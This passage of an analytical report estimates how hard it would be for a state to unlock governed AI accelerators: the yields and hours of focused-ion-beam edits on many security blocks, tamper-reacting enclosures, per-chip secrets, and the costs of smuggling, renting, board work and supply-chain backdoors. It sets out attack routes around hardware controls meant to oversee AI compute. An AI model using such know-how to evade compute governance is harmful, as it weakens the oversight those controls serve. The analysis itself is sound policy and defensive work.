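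Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority, and the block accepts only a licence signed for that number. This prevents the reuse of old licences. Whenever the chip powers up, the allowance starts at zero and the block needs a licence for a new number. The wiring that carries numbers and licences around the chip needs little protection, because tampering with it would only keep licences from reaching the blocks.

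Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The design's target is 10,000 chips or more, so it could succeed even if a state unlocked a few dozen. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. A state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious case.

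### What a thousand edits do to time and yield

Suppose unlocking a chip takes k edits, each edit succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the chip. The chip then survives all k edits with probability pᵏ, which replaces the survival rate for editing (s₂) in the throughput formula. The editing hours per chip rise in proportion to k. The table assumes one edit per block, one hour per edit and one instrument running 84 hours a week.

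| Edits per chip | Weeks on one instrument | Chips surviving if p = 0.9999 | If p = 0.999 | If p = 0.99 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.2 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 6 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 119 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically none |

For half the chips to survive 1,000 edits each, operators would have to ruin no more than one chip in about 1,400 edits. The best published success rate, from Avago's work on much older chips, is a little over 90%. At 90%, only 35% of chips would survive ten edits, and fewer than 1% would survive 44. Avago's figure comes from varied engineering jobs. Repeating an identical cut thousands of times could be far more reliable, but nobody has published a measurement of that.

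The base-case laboratory has 1,680 instrument hours a week, enough for 1.7 chips at 1,000 edits each. With p at 0.999, it would deliver about 30 working chips a year instead of 8,000, even if all 60 specialists could edit. The high-case laboratory, with 100 instruments, would deliver about 150 a year. With p at 0.99, the laboratory would use up about 27,000 chips for each one it unlocked.

An hour per edit may be an overestimate, because the operator would load the chip only once and could reuse much of the alignment. At six minutes per edit and with p at 0.999, the base-case laboratory would deliver about 300 chips a year. That is ten times as many as at an hour per edit, but still less than 4% of the output when each chip needs only one edit.

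### Edits that are not independent

Edits on the same chip probably do not succeed or fail independently. A chip that came out of polishing flat and even would be easier to edit everywhere, and a warped one harder. Suppose p is 0.9999 on half the chips and 0.9801 on the other half. The average is 0.99, but 45% of all chips would survive 1,000 edits, compared with 0.004% if every chip had the average. Damage could also build up, for example if each cut weakened an already thin die. Survival would then be lower than the formula predicts.

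The formula also treats any failed edit as ruining the chip, but accelerators tolerate some broken parts. Nvidia sells the server version of the H100 with 132 of its 144 cores switched on, partly so that it can use chips with defects. Suppose p is 0.99, 900 of the 1,000 edits are inside the 132 cores, where a failure disables only that core, and the other 100 are in circuits that every core needs. About 37% of chips would survive, and they would keep about 93% of their cores. A designer who wants failed edits to ruin chips should therefore put many blocks in shared circuits, such as the switches that carry data between cores.

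These designs increase the time needed per chip more dependably than they reduce the yield. Even when a failed edit means losing only one core, the laboratory still has to spend 1,000 hours on each chip. Leaving some cores locked would save time, but the state would lose their computing power.

The number of edits needed is uncertain. Petrie writes in one passage that an attacker would have to get past "every single" block, and in another that the attacker would have to disable the majority. With 1,000 blocks, a bare majority means about 500 edits, which halves the time and raises the chance of survival from 37% to 61% if p is 0.999. Petrie also suggests redundancy inside each block, such as several counters for the allowance, so that one edit would not defeat the block. If an attacker had to make two edits to each of the 1,000 blocks, the time would double to 24 weeks and the chance of survival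 would fall to 14%.

Petrie suggests two more ways to lower p. The designer can put the security transistors right beside the circuit they control, so that a slightly misplaced cut breaks the chip, or put some blocks in layers that are hard to reach, such as those inside a memory stack. Power wiring on the back of the die would have a similar effect. Petrie also makes a weaker argument, that chips below 7 nm have features too small for most common FIBs. It is weaker because a state would use specialised editors, and EAG has reported successful edits at 7 nm.

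### Shared flaws and the lack of a prototype

A thousand identical blocks may all have the same flaw. If their random numbers were predictable, an attacker might be able to reuse old licences on every block without opening the chip. If the chip had a computing path that no block controlled, software could send all its work that way. Either would be a class break, and the attacker would no longer need to make the 1,000 edits.

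The manufacturer could not correct such a flaw with an update, because the circuits are fixed in silicon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture than by editing chips one by one.

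In reply, Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip. One replaces the random number with a counter in permanent memory. Another checks licences with a secret key shared with the authority, which avoids the type of signature that a quantum computer might forge. A third uses no cryptography and accepts a licence only if it repeats chosen bits of a long stored secret.

If 1,000 blocks were divided equally among three designs and a flaw defeated one of them, an attacker would still need about 667 edits. These would take eight weeks, and 51% of chips would survive if p were 0.999. The defender would lose a third of the protection instead of all of it. Mixing designs therefore protects well against flaws inside the blocks, but not against a path that avoids every block. It also gives the designer more circuits to check, and some of the designs store secrets that an attacker could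 try to read.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block. A secure block may need circuits that detect deliberate disturbances and measures that stop its power use from revealing secrets, and experience with smart cards suggests that these take up considerable space. Petrie's main design stores no secret, so it has little need for the power-use measures. Even if protection made every block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up about 2% of an H100, and 1,000 blocks about 0.2%. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the blocks take up negligible space more than it weakens the idea of using many blocks.

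The lack of a working prototype is a bigger problem, because nobody has measured the time per edit, the number of edits needed or p on a real chip. James Petrie's profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists building off-switches for accelerators among Petrie's current projects. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a switch that disables or slows a GPU system when a trusted outside monitor sends a signal, but its design is different and doesn't test whether thousands of blocks would multiply an attacker's work.

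Adding more blocks can also harm honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a block fail that year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects the usual methods for testing chip components to keep the risk down.

### Enclosures that react to opening

A secure enclosure adds a stage to the attack before decapsulation. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a system whose two main parts are a small processor that checks whether the accelerator is being used within agreed rules and an enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. Ansari notes that a single enclosure is easier to harden than blocks spread across a chip, but is also a single point of failure.

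Signs of tampering do little to stop a state that breaks the rules openly, so the enclosure has to react to an intrusion. Sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in its walls, detect the intrusion, and the device then erases its secrets or permanently disables the accelerator. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

Erasing secrets protects the control only if the accelerator cannot run without them. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's firmware (its built-in software) with a key that is erased when the enclosure is damaged. But if all chips use the same firmware, a state needs only one usable copy, perhaps from a disloyal employee. After that, erasing the key would add little to the state's work on each chip.

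Disabling the accelerator is more effective. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would send a destructive voltage through the chip, which a manufacturer could add to existing products. Another option is to put many one-time electrical switches inside the chip, but these have to be part of the original design. Dalrymple (2025) argues in the talk *flexHEG* that a chip someone slices open "should fail bricked", meaning permanently useless. Dalrymple thinks this is possible, but is less certain about protection against physical attack than about software without exploitable bugs.

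Destroying a chip reliably is hard. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports that three of eight arrangements of small explosive charges failed in tests on graphics processors.

In the throughput formula, an enclosure multiplies the yield by another survival rate and adds specialist hours to each start. The table applies both changes to the base case, and all of its enclosure figures are assumptions.

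| Enclosure | Hours to open each enclosure | Chips surviving the opening | Working chips per week | Share of fleet unlocked in the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 154 | 68% |
| One per chip | 8 | 90% | 73 | 62% |
| One per chip | 8 | 50% | 51 | 34% |
| One per chip | 8 | 10% | 14 | 7% |
| One per chip | 80 | 90% | 13 | 62% |
| One per 72 chips | 80 | 90% | 133 | 62% |

A reaction that destroys most chips can reduce weekly output by about as much as an enclosure that takes two working weeks to open, but the reaction leaves the state with fewer chips it can eventually use. A chip destroyed while its enclosure is being opened wastes little of the laboratory's time, because no other work has gone into it, whereas a chip ruined at its 900th edit has already occupied an instrument for weeks.

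Petrie and Aarne expect an enclosure around a tray or a whole rack to be quicker to develop than one around a single chip. But large enclosures have a drawback, shown in the last row. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, so an attacker who safely opened an enclosure around the rack would have access to all of them.

There is little evidence for choosing between the rows. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the main US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and that the extra cost per device is difficult to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues also consider protection against well-resourced attackers an open problem. In a job advertisement for TamperSec,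 which is developing enclosures for AI hardware, jonathan h writes that the company's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to chips, but this is the seller's own claim.

### A different secret for each chip

If each chip holds a unique secret, the laboratory needs 10,000 successful readings instead of one to unlock a fleet of 10,000 chips. Unique secrets don't change how many hours each attempt takes or what share of attempts succeed.

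For designs that store a secret in each block, Petrie would go further and make every block's secret different. A chip with 1,000 such blocks would then need 1,000 readings. These would take 717 hours, or about eight and a half weeks on one instrument, at the 43 minutes per 256-bit key calculated earlier from a laser experiment on a simpler chip.

Chip designs that require more attacks help only if each attack is slow. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes a physical attack that defeats the protected areas of current processors in three minutes. At that speed, one specialist working 30 hours a week could attack 10,000 processors in about 17 weeks, even if each had its own secret.

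If each chip shares a secret with the authority, the authority has to keep a list of every chip's secret, and a spy who copied that list would have a class break. Signatures avoid this problem because a chip can create its own signing key for location checks and give the authority only the public half, which lets it check replies but not forge them.

### Cooling, repair and false alarms

Unique secrets and security blocks take up little room, but an enclosure interferes with cooling. According to Petrie and Aarne, one Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well, while an enclosure around both must let air or liquid through but keep tools out.

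Existing security products make compromises that would not suit a governed chip. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a device for protecting cryptographic keys, with baffles behind its air vents and switches that detect when someone removes the lid. It also explains how to turn tamper detection off. That option is reasonable when the owner wants the protection, but the owner of a governed chip is the likely attacker.

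Repair is a harder problem, because an enclosure that technicians can open for maintenance gives an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If each accelerator needs repair every two to five years on average, the range used earlier, between 13 and 28 accelerators in a sealed rack of 72 would develop a fault in the first year, and technicians could not reach them to fix even simple faults. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators in each enclosure, which would be expensive at these fault rates.

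False alarms are especially serious when the reaction is permanent. A sensor cannot always distinguish an attack from a hard knock during shipping, and a dead battery either leaves the chip unprotected or has to count as an attack. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but raise the share of chips that survive a careful attack. Explosive charges would add costs for permits, safe handling and containment.

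Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the acceptable increase in cost is 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the system, and 20% if leaders strongly support it. If false alarms destroyed 1% of accelerators a year, the losses over four years would use up almost all of the 5% allowance.

Cheaper protection exists for less demanding tasks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for simple enclosures, sensors, signal jamming and surprise inspections would add less than 1% to the cost of a cluster. These measures are meant to stop data from leaking out of a guarded building that inspectors can enter. They would offer little protection once a state had taken the chips to its own laboratory.

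## The cost of each unlocked chip and the cheaper alternatives

Ansari calls it "economically implausible" for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. By adding prices to the throughput formula, we can roughly check that judgement and compare the attack with other ways of getting the same computing power.

### Instruments, wages and ruined chips

The cost of a working chip has three parts: instrument time, specialist time and the other chips that the laboratory ruins along the way.

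K = (h₁ × r₁ + h₂ × r₂) ÷ Y + P × (1 − Y) ÷ Y

- K is the cost per working chip, leaving out the price of the working chip itself.
- h₁ and h₂ are the instrument hours and specialist hours that an average chip start uses.
- r₁ and r₂ are the costs of an instrument hour and a specialist hour.
- P is the price of a governed chip.
- Y is the yield.

An instrument that costs $4.5 million, lasts five years and runs 84 hours a week costs about $206 per hour of use. Upkeep at a tenth of the price each year adds about $103, so $300 an hour is a reasonable round figure. A specialist might cost $100 per productive hour, or $156,000 a year, which is probably high for China. All of these rates are assumptions.

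In the base case, each chip the laboratory starts on takes 4 instrument hours and 8 specialist hours, which together cost $2,000. At a yield of 0.684, that is $2,900 per unlocked chip. The laboratory also ruins 0.46 of a chip for each one it unlocks. At $30,000 a chip, an older round figure for an H100, this adds $13,900 and brings K, the total cost per unlocked chip, to $16,800.

Ruined chips cost more than laboratory work when the failure rate exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the price of a chip. If an attempt costs $2,000 and a chip costs $30,000, that threshold is 6.7%, below the 32% failure rate assumed in the base case. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the security features in Nvidia's processors, warns that invasive attacks on modern packages have a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. This is a judgement about possible attackers, not a measured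 rate, but it makes a failure rate below 6.7% seem unlikely.

The model leaves out some costs. In the base case the instruments are idle for almost half their usable hours, and paying for those hours would add about $1,500 per working chip. Identification costs more. If it occupied the whole laboratory for a year and ruined 500 chips worth $75,000 each, it would cost about $73 million. That would add $7,300 per chip if the state then unlocked 10,000 chips, or $73,000 if it unlocked only 1,000.

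### What a ruined chip is worth

A more current price is available for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell accelerator. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 26 November that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s, five to six times the US price. That is up to $425,000 per chip in China, compared with $71,000 to $85,000 in the United States. Both figures are slightly too high for the chip alone, because a server contains other expensive parts.

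The table uses a US price of $75,000. The harshest values come from the earlier tables. With those values, a start costs about $6,500 and the laboratory ruins 2.6 chips for each one it unlocks.

| Price per chip | Origin of the price | K, base case | Share of K from ruined chips, base case | K, harshest values |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $30,000 | Assumed: round figure for an H100 | $16,800 | 83% | $100,000 |
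| $75,000 | Derived: US price of a B300 server | $37,600 | 92% | $216,000 |
| $425,000 | Derived: highest asking price in China | $199,000 | 99% | $1,116,000 |

At $75,000 a chip, laboratory work would have to cost about twelve times as much as assumed before it exceeded the loss from broken chips. A state trying to save money should therefore work more slowly and break fewer chips. If an extra 8 specialist hours per start raised the yield from 0.684 to 0.75, the laboratory would spend $800 more on each start, but K would fall from $37,600 to $28,700. The laboratory would also unlock fewer chips each week, because specialist time limits its output.

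Chinese asking prices are for unrestricted chips, so they overstate what a state loses when it ruins a locked one. At a yield of 0.684, a buyer who could get an unrestricted chip for $425,000 should pay at most $289,000 for a locked one it plans to unlock. A state might pay much less if it could buy governed chips openly. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reports that Nvidia has sent AI chips to China legally under tightly controlled terms. If future lawful exports carried locks, the $75,000 row would be the closest guide.

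A state may also already hold chips that it can neither use nor sell because their licences have expired. Ruining one of these chips costs it no further money, so the cost per working chip is only the $2,900 of laboratory work. Each failure still leaves the state with one fewer chip to try to unlock, which matters if it cannot get more.

### Happel's estimate of $1,000

Jonathan Happel, whose company TamperSec develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, gave a much lower estimate in an online discussion of chip off-switches. He said a single modification to a chip's logic would probably cost less than $1,000. Happel assumed a FIB rental rate of $100 to $350 an hour, less than an hour of editing, and about a day of preparation if the laboratory modifies only one chip.

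This is reasonable as an estimate of laboratory work. An hour on the instrument and eight hours of preparation at $100 an hour cost between $900 and $1,150, about half as much as a base-case start. Lower wages, or preparing several chips together, would bring the total below $1,000.

But Happel did not count ruined chips. If each chip costs $75,000, the ruined ones alone would cost more than $1,000 per working chip unless at least 98.7% of attempts succeeded. No published work on circuit edits reports a success rate near that, even on much older chips.

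The preparation time is also a weak guide to accelerators, because it comes from the work by Zonenberg and colleagues on a cheap microcontroller. Another participant noted that the researchers had only read that chip's memory, not modified it. Happel replied that reading and modifying a chip use the same machine, so the cost should still hold. That answers the objection for the hourly rate, but not for the number of hours or the share of chips that survive. Happel also said that gallium beams have a limit of about 7 nanometres and that helium beams, which can cut more finely, cost three to five times as much. If an accelerator needed a helium beam, an hour of editing could cost up to $1,750 by these figures.

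TamperSec would benefit if buyers believed that chips without enclosures were easy to modify, which is a reason to check the estimate. Its hourly rate agrees with what university laboratories charge, but it leaves out ruined chips, which is a bigger problem than any bias in the rate.

Happel said that a research project was working out more accurate costs for specific attacks and would publish within two or three months. No such study appears to have come out by December 2026. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) state that an attacker with physical access might be able to extract the keys used in location checks, but they give no costs. They propose to make these keys unnecessary by recognising each chip from tiny manufacturing differences. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run of their program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better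 of two runs did so every time.

If the method worked at scale, a state could no longer hide a diverted chip by copying its key. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a location check depends on differences of milliseconds. An attacker who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 4,300 kilometres without its reply arriving late. Tee and Happel acknowledge this type of attack and call for more testing before anyone relies on the method.

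### Does the cost rule out thousands of chips?

In the same discussion, another commenter expected that editing more than 10,000 chips would be completely infeasible, but said this was based on general principle, not specific knowledge. The commenter was assuming a chip with checking circuits in many places, where an attacker would have to change every circuit without damaging the wiring above it. Happel's figure was for a single modification, so both could be right.

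The point about the wiring does not apply to an H100, because a laboratory can get in from the back of the chip. The point about numbers is much stronger. At 1,000 edits per chip and an hour per edit, 10,000 chips would take 10 million instrument hours, even if no chip broke. That would occupy 2,290 instruments for a year, which is more than the world's total output of FIB-SEMs of every kind over seven years.

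If each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, editing would also cost about $1.1 million per working chip, or $720,000 if operators immediately noticed every fatal mistake and stopped work on that chip. At six minutes per edit, those figures would fall to about $114,000 and $72,000. The commenter's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly a laboratory could repeat an edit, which nobody has measured on an accelerator.

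Ansari's judgement covers any chip that a state edits or probes individually, but the cost model does not support it for a chip that needs only one edit. At a purchase price of $75,000 a chip and base-case values, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $376 million, or about $1.1 billion including the purchase of the chips that survive. Buying 10,000 ungoverned B300s on the black market at the highest Chinese asking price would cost $4.25 billion. Unlocking would still cost less under the values least favourable to the attacker, at about $2.9 billion including the chips.

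Petrie considers a $1 billion budget for a secret non-state project. At base-case values, that budget would pay for about 8,900 unlocked chips, if the project could hire the staff and buy the instruments. If each chip needed 1,000 one-hour edits, it would pay for about 720 to 1,040.

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-proof measures, which no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat, from tamper-resistant ones, which cost more to defeat than some attackers can afford. A control that one edit defeats is at best tamper-resistant. The cost of defeating it might stop a company but would not stop a rich state. O'Gara and colleagues add that FIBs and other tools for attacking hardware are becoming more accessible, which should lower the cost over time.

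Ansari wants controls that cost a company more to defeat than to comply with. A state with no lawful chip supply to lose would instead compare the cost of unlocking chips with the cost of its other illicit or domestic options.

### Looking for a class break first

A state should spend at most roughly the chance of success multiplied by the cost of the per-chip work it would avoid when searching for a class break. If unlocking 10,000 chips individually would cost $37,600 each, a search with a 10% chance of success is worth up to $37.6 million.

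Ten specialists cost about $1.6 million a year at the assumed wage. Their search would be worth paying for even with a 0.4% chance of success each year. Testing chips, instruments and computing would add to the cost, but a state with thousands of locked chips would still have good reason to keep a research team working while the production line ran. The benefit grows with the size of the fleet. With 100,000 chips and a 10% chance of success, the same search would be worth $376 million.

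### Work on the circuit board

Some controls depend on parts outside the main die, such as separate memory or a security chip on the circuit board. Attacking those parts requires no thinning or FIB. One such attack is TEE.fail, the three-minute attack on protected areas of processors that Schneier describes. Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes it as low-cost and simple, and reports that it defeats the latest protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Three minutes of a specialist's time costs $5 at the rate assumed above, but the attacker also needs some hardware and control of the machine's operating system.

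TEE.fail exposes data that a processor should keep secret, which is different from defeating a licence check. Board repair prices are a more cautious guide to the cost of physical work outside the die. One Shenzhen firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per processor, according to the Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published. At those prices, board work on 10,000 chips would cost $14 million to $28 million. The two Shenzhen firms in that story could together handle that many in a little over 14 months at their stated maximum rates. The main die would stay in its package, so few chips should be lost.

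A designer can close off much of this route. *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, found that implementation errors were the root cause of the cases researchers cite most often. Better sensors on the board would not correct such errors. The designer would have to make sure that the control does not rely on parts an owner can replace, for example by putting the check inside the main die, as Petrie's security blocks do.

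Board work is therefore a serious threat mainly to early controls that reuse existing parts. A state would test for it first, because it requires only skills that repair technicians already have.

### Sabotage before the chip is sold

Ansari worries more about a supply-chain backdoor, which could weaken an entire production run at once, than about editing chips one by one. Planting the backdoor would take an intelligence operation. No public estimate of its cost exists, but the cost would hardly depend on the number of chips.

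Such an operation has to succeed before the manufacturer makes the chips, so it can't help a state unlock chips it already holds. The risk of discovery also grows with the scale of the operation. One countermeasure in Petrie's paper is to audit a sample of finished chips. If saboteurs had altered 1% of a production run of a million chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95% of the time. If the inspection destroyed the sampled chips, it would cost $22.5 million at $75,000 a chip, or $22.50 for each chip in the run.

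The sample only helps if inspectors can recognise the alteration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to check that a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its design. It describes untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for any verification that relies on features inside the chip. Such a check would also miss a weakness in the original design, because the layout would still match the code.

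### Chips that were never locked

No accelerator on sale in December 2026 has a lock that would take a laboratory to defeat, so smuggled chips are the most direct alternative. Their price has risen quickly. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the price of a B300 server in China more than doubled in about six months, from 4 million yuan, by June 2026. At the mid-2025 exchange rate, 4 million yuan is about $560,000, or $70,000 per chip, which is close to the US price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November, apparently for the same kind of machine. Ferreira's figure 17 days later was $3.4 million.

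These are asking prices from sellers in an illegal export trade, and a large buyer might negotiate a discount or push the price up further through the size of its order. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after a new US rule on remote access to chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months, so the resale market may currently be able to supply one such project. Whether it could supply many depends on how many chips are smuggled.

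Once new models carry locks, the only chips without them will be older ones, which will wear out and fall behind newer models. A state could delay needing a laboratory for several years by stockpiling chips beforehand.

### Renting and domestic chips

A state can also rent accelerators in a foreign data centre, where the owner has valid licences and the chips are in an approved place. At an assumed rate of $5 an hour, renting a B300 continuously for a year would cost about $44,000, and renting 10,000 would cost $438 million. The state would not need a laboratory, and no chips would be ruined in failed attacks.

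Renting is becoming harder for Chinese customers. The rule that Stan reports is meant to block indirect access, and according to Downing, Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a "51% non-Chinese quota". If the quota applied to capacity, Chinese customers could still rent up to 49% of that capacity. A provider can also end the contract or report what it sees, so rented chips are a poor choice for a secret military project or for running a stolen model.

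Domestic chips avoid foreign control. BNN Bloomberg described Huawei's products in 2025 as less powerful than Nvidia's, and demand for banned Nvidia chips remained high. But a domestic chip that did a quarter of a B300's work would still be a better purchase than an unlocked B300 if it cost less than about $28,000, before counting the extra electricity and networking.

A state's supply of domestic chips depends on its factories. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key areas of chipmaking, and another that its domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also describes a model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up innovation in the rival country. A successful lock could have the same effect by giving the state another reason to invest in factories.

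The table compares the routes for one B300, and except where stated the cost includes buying the governed chip for $75,000.

| Route | Cost per usable chip | Origin of the cost | Main limit on scale |
|---|---:|---|---|
| One edit per chip | $113,000 | Base case | Laboratory throughput |
| One edit per chip, harshest values | $291,000 | Mixed | Laboratory throughput |
| 1,000 one-hour edits per chip | $1.0–1.4 million | Assumed | Instrument hours |
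| Class break | $75,000 plus a share of the search | Derived | Whether a flaw exists and someone finds it |
| Circuit-board work | $76,000–78,000 | Borrowed: repair prices | Whether the control trusts parts on the board |
| Supply-chain sabotage | $75,000 plus a share of the operation | No estimate | Access before manufacture, and discovery |
| Smuggled chip without a lock | Up to $425,000 | Derived: asking price | Supply of unlocked chips |
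| Rented chip | $44,000 a year, with no purchase | Assumed | Provider's consent and US rules |
| Domestic chip | No estimate | – | Factory output and chip performance |

The value of a laboratory depends heavily on the smuggling premium. When ungoverned chips cost $70,000 in China, a state had no reason to pay $113,000 for an unlocked one. At a price of $425,000 for an ungoverned chip, unlocking a $75,000 governed chip saves money even if only about one attempt in five succeeds. Better enforcement against smugglers would therefore make a laboratory more attractive, unless it also kept governed chips out of the state's hands.

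## The fleet size at which repetition becomes the limit

A state that finds no class break, and cannot get enough chips without locks, has to edit its governed chips one at a time. With a few hundred chips, most of the delay comes from finding an edit that works. With a few hundred thousand, most of it comes from repeating the edit. The changeover comes at

N = T × t

- N is the number of working chips above which repetition is the main obstacle.
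- T is the laboratory's throughput, which is 154 chips a week in the base case.
- t is the time available, in weeks.

The right value of t depends on what the state is racing against, which could be its own research, a fixed deadline or the growth of everyone else's computing power. N is the number of chips that leave the laboratory in working order, so at the base-case yield of 0.684, the fleet has to be about 46% larger than N.

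### Research time

If identification takes 26 weeks, N is 154 × 26, or about 4,000 working chips from a fleet of about 5,900. At that size, finding the attack and repeating it each take the state half a year.

Above that size, faster identification saves a shrinking share of the total time. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 91 weeks, 26 for identification and 65 for exploitation. Halving the identification time would save 14% of the total, and doubling the exploitation throughput would save 36%. For 100,000 chips the total is 676 weeks, and the same two improvements would save 2% and 48%.

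The 26 weeks are an assumption, but a few documented attacks took about that long. Christopher Tarnovsky, a security engineer, used a FIB to read data from a hardened security chip made by Infineon. According to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010), the project took six months, after which Tarnovsky could get into another chip in six or seven hours. Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010) gives the duration as about nine months, which would raise the base-case threshold to 6,000. Tarnovsky told Wilson that most of the time went into learning the method, not into overcoming the manufacturer's defences.

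For one person, repetition becomes the limit at a much smaller fleet size. Six months at 40 hours a week is about 1,040 hours, so after about 160 chips Tarnovsky would have spent longer repeating the attack than discovering it.

Attacks in a public contest took a similar amount of time. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from its new microcontroller within a month. Nobody succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries by then, including the FIB work by Zonenberg and colleagues. Another winner, Marius Muench, described "a multi-month project" with many dead ends.

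These chips were far simpler than an accelerator. Tarnovsky bought them in bulk for pennies and used up many, whereas a state would pay perhaps $75,000 for every accelerator it ruined while learning. But a state could put several teams on the problem and might have a stolen layout file.

Published attacks are also a biased sample, because people who fail rarely write about it. The Xbox One games console went about 12 years before anyone broke into the first code it runs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. That is the time until somebody succeeded, which is weak evidence of how long anyone worked. If identification took 12 years, the base-case threshold would be 96,000 chips, but the chips would be obsolete before the laboratory unlocked the first one.

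The research time can also fall almost to zero. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), which rates attacks on car electronics, explains that the first attacker needs weeks or months to study a component, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. A state that stole a working procedure from another state would be a follower, so repeating the attack on each chip would be its main obstacle even with a few hundred chips.

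### A deadline of one year

In a year, the base-case laboratory delivers about 8,000 working chips and uses up 11,700 governed ones. A state might have only a year if it expected new sanctions or wanted a model before a rival had one.

How quickly hardware becomes outdated gives some support for choosing a year. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. If a state started building the base-case laboratory at that launch and did the research during the two years of construction, it would have 0.7 to 1.9 years left for exploitation, enough for 5,600 to 15,200 working chips.

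Petrie's limit of 10,000 unauthorised chips is close to what the base-case laboratory could deliver in that time. A somewhat larger laboratory, with 14 instruments in use and 75 specialists, could deliver 10,000 in a year. So if one edit per chip defeats the control, having to repeat it on every chip does not protect Petrie's goal by a comfortable margin.

### Loss of value over time

A deadline treats a chip delivered on the last day as equal to one delivered on the first, and a chip delivered a day late as worthless. In a race with other developers, value falls gradually. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. If a chip's value is its share of the world's capacity, a chip unlocked after t months is worth

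v(t) = 2^(−t/9)

compared with the same chip on the first day. A chip is worth half as much after nine months and a quarter as much after eighteen.

The base-case laboratory delivers about 667 working chips a month. In the first nine months it delivers about 6,000, which are worth about 4,330 first-day chips because their average value is 72%. The next nine months bring the same number of chips at half the value, and so on. The total is 4,330 + 2,165 + 1,083 + …, which approaches about 8,700 however long the work continues. In calculus the same sum is

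667 × ∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/9) dt = 667 × 9 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 667 × 13.0 ≈ 8,700.

Even if the laboratory worked forever, its total output would therefore be worth at most about 13 months of output at full value, with 60% of that coming from the first year. If the state also spends its first six months on identification, every delivery comes six months later and the total falls to about 5,500.

Epoch AI's figure is for the chips sold in each quarter, and the state's share depends on the stock already in use. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. Petrie and Aarne give a growth rate for the installed stock of Nvidia chips, 2.3 times a year, which is almost the same. Other measures of growth lead to somewhat different limits:

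| What the state is compared with | Growth | Months of output | Limit in first-day chips |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6 times in a year | 7.9 | 5,200 |
| The largest single AI data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 10.1 | 6,700 |
| New capacity sold worldwide | Doubles every 9 months | 13.0 | 8,700 |
| Installed Nvidia stock | 2.3 times a year | 14.4 | 9,600 |

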